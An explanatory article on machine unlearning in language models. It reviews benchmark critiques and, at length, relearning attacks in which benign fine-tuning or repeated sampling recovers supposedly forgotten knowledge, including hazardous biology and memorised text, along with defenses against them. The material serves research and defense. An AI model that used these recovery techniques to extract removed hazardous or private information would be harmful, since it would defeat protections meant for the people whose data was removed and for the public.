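To improve the tests themselves, Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers specify exactly which data a model has to forget, ask questions in several formats and keep some of them secret until the final evaluation. They also recommend favoring data added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, because it is then practical to retrain a model without that data for comparison. Another recommendation is to use membership inference, the attack that PrivacyGuard uses, to measure what remains.

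The researchers also recommend reserving the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and using "censorship" or "alignment" for suppressing a dangerous topic wherever the model learned it. RMU, which illustrates the difference, reduced accuracy on ordinary college virology from 52.4% to 25.9%. This counts as damage on the benchmark, but a model that had never read anything close to the dangerous material might also know less virology. The researchers also recommend that papers specify what kind of user or attacker a method is supposed to withstand, including whether that person can download the weights.

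However, Thaker and colleagues doubt that better tests will be enough, and want more work on methods with guarantees. In one approach, a developer could divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To delete a record, the developer would retrain only the model that had used it, which would take about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain on all the data.

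They also recommend differential privacy, which would leave little to unlearn when one person withdraws. The difficulty is that many people may withdraw. Leaving delta aside, applying the definition once for each of $k$ deleted records gives

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With an epsilon of 0.5, one deletion allows a factor of 1.6, but 20 deletions allow a factor of about 22,000. Keeping the bound tight for a large group requires much more noise. The researchers hope for a less demanding definition of unlearning that is still provable.

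### How benchmark designers responded

In response, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) introduced BLUR in *RUBY*, a benchmark that adds joined questions to four existing benchmarks. One example joins a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, a different series of novels. There are 400 such pairs for TOFU, 200 for Harry Potter and 1,702 for RWKU, a benchmark about celebrities. BLUR also replaces several wrong answers, rather than just one, with forbidden terms, and includes data for testing relearning. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones.

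Some questions have no clear right response, even in principle. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking a model that is supposed to have forgotten about biological weapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient is a potent toxin. Joining two unrelated questions avoids this difficulty because each half has a clear answer, but it leaves the harder cases untested.

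Three of TOFU's five designers contributed to a broader critique, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. In it, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that some tests add new information to a model, making it hard to tell what the model had retained from what it learned during the test. They also object to relying on measures such as multiple-choice accuracy. Their criticism applies both to claims that unlearning has failed and to claims that it has worked.

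Researchers now compare unlearning methods with guardrails more often. *GUARD* (2025), which restricts a model's answers as it generates them, includes prompts and output filters among its baselines, but its experiments still use TOFU and the Harry Potter books. *OpenUnlearning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, puts benchmarks, methods and measures into one software framework because differences between implementations had made results hard to compare. This makes comparisons fairer, but the results are still uninformative if a benchmark's questions are weak.

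In *Leak@k*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found another problem with the scoring. Standard tests usually have the model pick its most likely word at every step, which gives the same answer each time. When the researchers let models choose words partly at random, as PrivacyGuard's extraction test assumes, sensitive information reliably came back with almost all existing unlearning methods.

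## What did the relearning study find, and has it held up?

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues recovered unlearned information from models by fine-tuning them on small amounts of text that didn't contain it. About two years later, Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered unlearned information by sampling many answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues concluded that current approximate unlearning suppresses a model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Research since 2024 mostly supports that conclusion but disputes part of the explanation, and a few newer methods are much harder to reverse.

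Hu wrote the paper with Yiwei Fu, Steven Wu and Virginia Smith, and they released it as a preprint in June 2024. They presented it at an ICML workshop that year as *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*. The title of a NeurIPS workshop version had "LLMs" instead of "Models". For ICLR 2025 they renamed it *Unlearning or Obfuscating? Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs via Benign Relearning* and added a sentence to the abstract saying that current methods "simply suppress the model outputs". Hu's home page still has the older title and lists Pratiksha Thaker as a fifth author, but the conference record and Fu's page list only four.

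### Reviving a fact or teaching it again

Suppose a hospital makes a model unlearn a patient's diagnosis, and the model gives the diagnosis again after further fine-tuning. The model may have learned the diagnosis from the new training data, or the fine-tuning may have revived what was still in its weights. The unlearning failed only in the second case, and nobody can tell which case it is if the new data contain the diagnosis.

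Some earlier tests had this problem. Hu and colleagues point to one that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked who Harry's friends were, which the books answer. They therefore kept the test answers out of their own retraining text, and they also gave that text to a model that had never learned the material. In a test with invented authors, an unlearned model produced a missing book title in 40% of cases after 30 steps of training, while the model that had never learned the material produced none after the same training. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from something left in the unlearned model.

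### The name-pair experiment

In the clearest demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long strings of common English first names until it could recite them. Some strings repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" at several positions. The researchers then made the model unlearn those strings and checked that it no longer produced the pair.

For retraining, they cut each string off at "Anthony", so the model never saw "Mark". Finally they gave it 100 new, shuffled lists of names, each ending in "Anthony", and counted how often "Mark" came next:

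| Retraining steps | Pair had appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The more often the two names had occurred together, the more easily one brought back the other. A pair that had appeared only once did not return within 17 steps. If the same holds for real data, frequently repeated details about a celebrity are at greater risk of being recovered than a remark about a private person that occurs in one document.

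Hu and colleagues blame the way most unlearning methods define forgetting. For a text $x$ in the forget set, a typical method minimizes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|}\ell(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens and $\ell$ is lower when the model finds token $x_i$ less likely after the tokens before it. Each token therefore gets its own penalty, and nothing in the formula removes the connections between tokens.

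Suppose the original model gives "Anthony" a probability of 90% and then gives "Mark" 90% after "Anthony". It produces the pair 81% of the time. If unlearning lowers both probabilities to 1%, the pair appears once in 10,000 tries and seems forgotten. Retraining then raises "Anthony" back to 90%. If unlearning had suppressed each name separately, "Mark" would stay at 1% and the pair would still be rare. In the experiment, "Mark" became more likely as "Anthony" did, although no retraining example contained "Mark".

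The researchers also varied the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, compared with 20% of tests for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish. They concluded that related text works better. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, which is odd if the name itself triggers the memory.

### Invented authors and Harry Potter

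In the TOFU test, the researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten of the benchmark's invented authors. They then retrained it on material about one book by each author and asked it to name the author's other books. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law", followed by babble. After 30 steps of retraining on material about the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan", which it was unlikely to have guessed.

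The model's answer depended on the amount of retraining. After 15 steps it made up a different title, and after 48 it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a distorted copy of the title in the retraining text. The researchers counted only exact titles as correct, so "The Whispering Heart" counted as a failure when the real title was "The Whisper of Hearts".

In the first of two Harry Potter tests, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the retraining text and asked ten questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model output "Emily", the retrained model output "Hermione Granger", and the model with four times as much retraining output "Dolores Umbridge".

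In both the TOFU test and this one, retraining recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had run for only a few steps. Longer unlearning was harder to reverse. This may have been because more of the knowledge was gone, or because the unlearning had started to damage the model's ability to write at all, as the babble after "Tensor Law" suggests.

In the second Harry Potter test, the researchers had a model memorize an excerpt from one of the novels, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then retrained it on general descriptions of Harry, Ron and Hermione written by GPT-4. Given the first half of a passage, the retrained model came much closer to the original second half than the unlearned model did, and it reproduced some passages word for word. The descriptions didn't help a model that had never memorized the excerpt. The test used only 15 passages, however, and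 in at least one case the retrained model continued with text from the wrong part of the book.

On WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge, fine-tuning on harmless public text also restored much of the answer quality that unlearning had removed.

### How far the results reach

All the models were small, at most about eight billion parameters, and are now old. Hu and colleagues also tried the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B, but common unlearning methods didn't remove the hazardous knowledge from it, so there was nothing to relearn. The researchers suspect that unlearning from academic articles doesn't carry over to a model trained mainly to answer questions.

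The results also depend on how one measures recovery. RMU, the method that did best on dangerous biology in the guardrail study, scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget set at one layer. The table shows what happened to a model treated with RMU. A GPT-4 judge scored the written answers from 1 to 10.

| Stage | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
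| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |

Relearning reversed most of the unlearning by the first measure but achieved almost nothing by the second, the written score, because the model mostly repeated a single token. A modified attack that required knowing which layer RMU had altered raised the written score to 4.84, which shows that much of the knowledge was still there. But an attacker who didn't know the layer would have gotten little usable text, so "simply suppress" is too strong for that case.

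An attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model, by downloading its weights or using a fine-tuning service, so chat access alone isn't enough. Hu and colleagues didn't test relearning against guardrails, and they name prompt filters as a simple defense. Such a filter could block the relearned answer only if the model still runs on the developer's servers.

### Shared topic or shared wording?

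Hu and colleagues attributed relearning mainly to how closely the new text relates to the forgotten text. BLUR, the 2025 benchmark by Hu and others, seemed to confirm this. Descriptions of Harry Potter revived more forgotten answers than general text about wizards, which revived more than "Lorem ipsum" filler.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and found them flawed because the retraining sets differed in size, so a model could get more training steps from one than from another. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, the filler worked about as well as the descriptions. Filler can't teach a model about Harry Potter, so this result strengthens the case that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

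They then tested the effects of topic and wording separately on TOFU. The model had to unlearn the answers to questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but for different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, even though they appeared in that set. The second set didn't contain the names, but retraining on it brought them back after a few updates.

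The reason seems to be that unlearning mostly suppresses the wrong words. The answers to the full-name questions begin with something like "The full name of the author is", and Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed this repeated phrase more than the name after it. Retraining on the phrase restores both it and the name. Much the same happened in the name-pair experiment, where retraining on "Anthony" brought back "Mark". This may also explain why a list of women's names worked better than Japanese text ending in the right name, since the women's names had the same format as the forgotten strings.

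The evidence is weaker for less uniform text. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity of wording as

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. In the TOFU test, the set with the same wording scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions and the set on the same topic 0.23, a large difference. BLUR's sets all score between 0.18 and 0.23. On all three of its benchmarks the set closest in topic is also the closest in wording, so those scores can't show which of the two matters.

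### Making unlearning harder to reverse

If repeated wording is the weakness, a developer can vary the wording before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining in the original wording no longer brought any names back. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which did less damage. Its average score on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for ordinary unlearning. A harder test is whether an attacker could get around this by paraphrasing the retraining questions too.

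Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, changed the training procedure instead. Relearning usually makes only small changes to the weights, so they looked for weights $w$ at which no small change $\delta$ does much to undo the forgetting:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L(w+\delta).$$

Here $L$ is the forget loss and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. This is sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training away from "sharp" solutions that a small change to the model's weights can undo. On WMDP and MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, it and related methods consistently made models more resistant to relearning. They also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The relearning attacks used a small number of examples from the forget set, so it is hard to tell whether the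 models revived old knowledge or learned it again from those examples.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found the benefits of the sharpness-aware method inconsistent and offered a different account of the problem. When a model processes the forget set, its internal activations vary mostly along a few directions, the "dominant components". Many other directions, the "minor components", each account for a little of the variation. The researchers found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant components and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is about

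$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses about 3%.

Their method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant components from the calculation of the unlearning loss, so that training has to work through the minor ones. They added it to an unlearning method called MLP Breaking, alone and together with CIR, an earlier technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that filters the dominant components out of each training update. One test had Llama-3.1-8B unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events. The researchers then retrained it on 80% of the events and tested it on the rest, which again kept the answers out of the retraining data. The figures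 are accuracy in percent:

| Method | Dates, after unlearning | Dates, after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| With MCU | 29.0 | 49.5 | 61.5 |
| With CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| With both | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

The combination is a big improvement and hardly affects general knowledge. Most of the benefit comes from CIR, however, since MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by only two points. Removing the dominant components still seems to matter, because removing the same number of random directions worked less well on WMDP. But the main tests measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers, and the earlier results with RMU show that written answers can give a very different result. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks to future work.

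Another option is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using a network with random starting weights, and found that the new network resisted relearning. This fits the conclusion of Hu and colleagues. If unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights but keeps it out of the answers, a network that learns only from the answers shouldn't pick it up. The disadvantage is that training another network takes extra computation, which approximate unlearning was supposed to avoid.

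### Robustness in 2026

In their developers' own tests, the best of these defenses let fine-tuning recover little, but none guarantees that the knowledge is gone. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still lists relearning among the field's main weaknesses. It describes research that found unlearning no more robust than ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, because both mostly hide knowledge. Yoon and colleagues partly disagree, since safety training was far easier to reverse than unlearning in their tests.

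New methods can still do very well on standard tests and badly on relearning tests. *BLADE* (August 2026) introduces a method that had by far the best forgetting score of eight methods on one part of TOFU, but the paper reports that the method's performance drops when someone fine-tunes the model on the forget set. This attack is harsher than benign relearning but less informative, because the retraining data contain the answers, so even a model that had truly forgotten the authors in TOFU could learn about them again.

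A failed attack doesn't prove forgetting either. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found that relearning by fine-tuning mostly failed on image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of pictures, but the classifiers still grouped the forgotten pictures together internally. The researchers rebuilt the missing class from the average features of a few of these pictures and restored most of the lost accuracy, in some cases with a single picture. Their proposed defense scatters the groups during unlearning.
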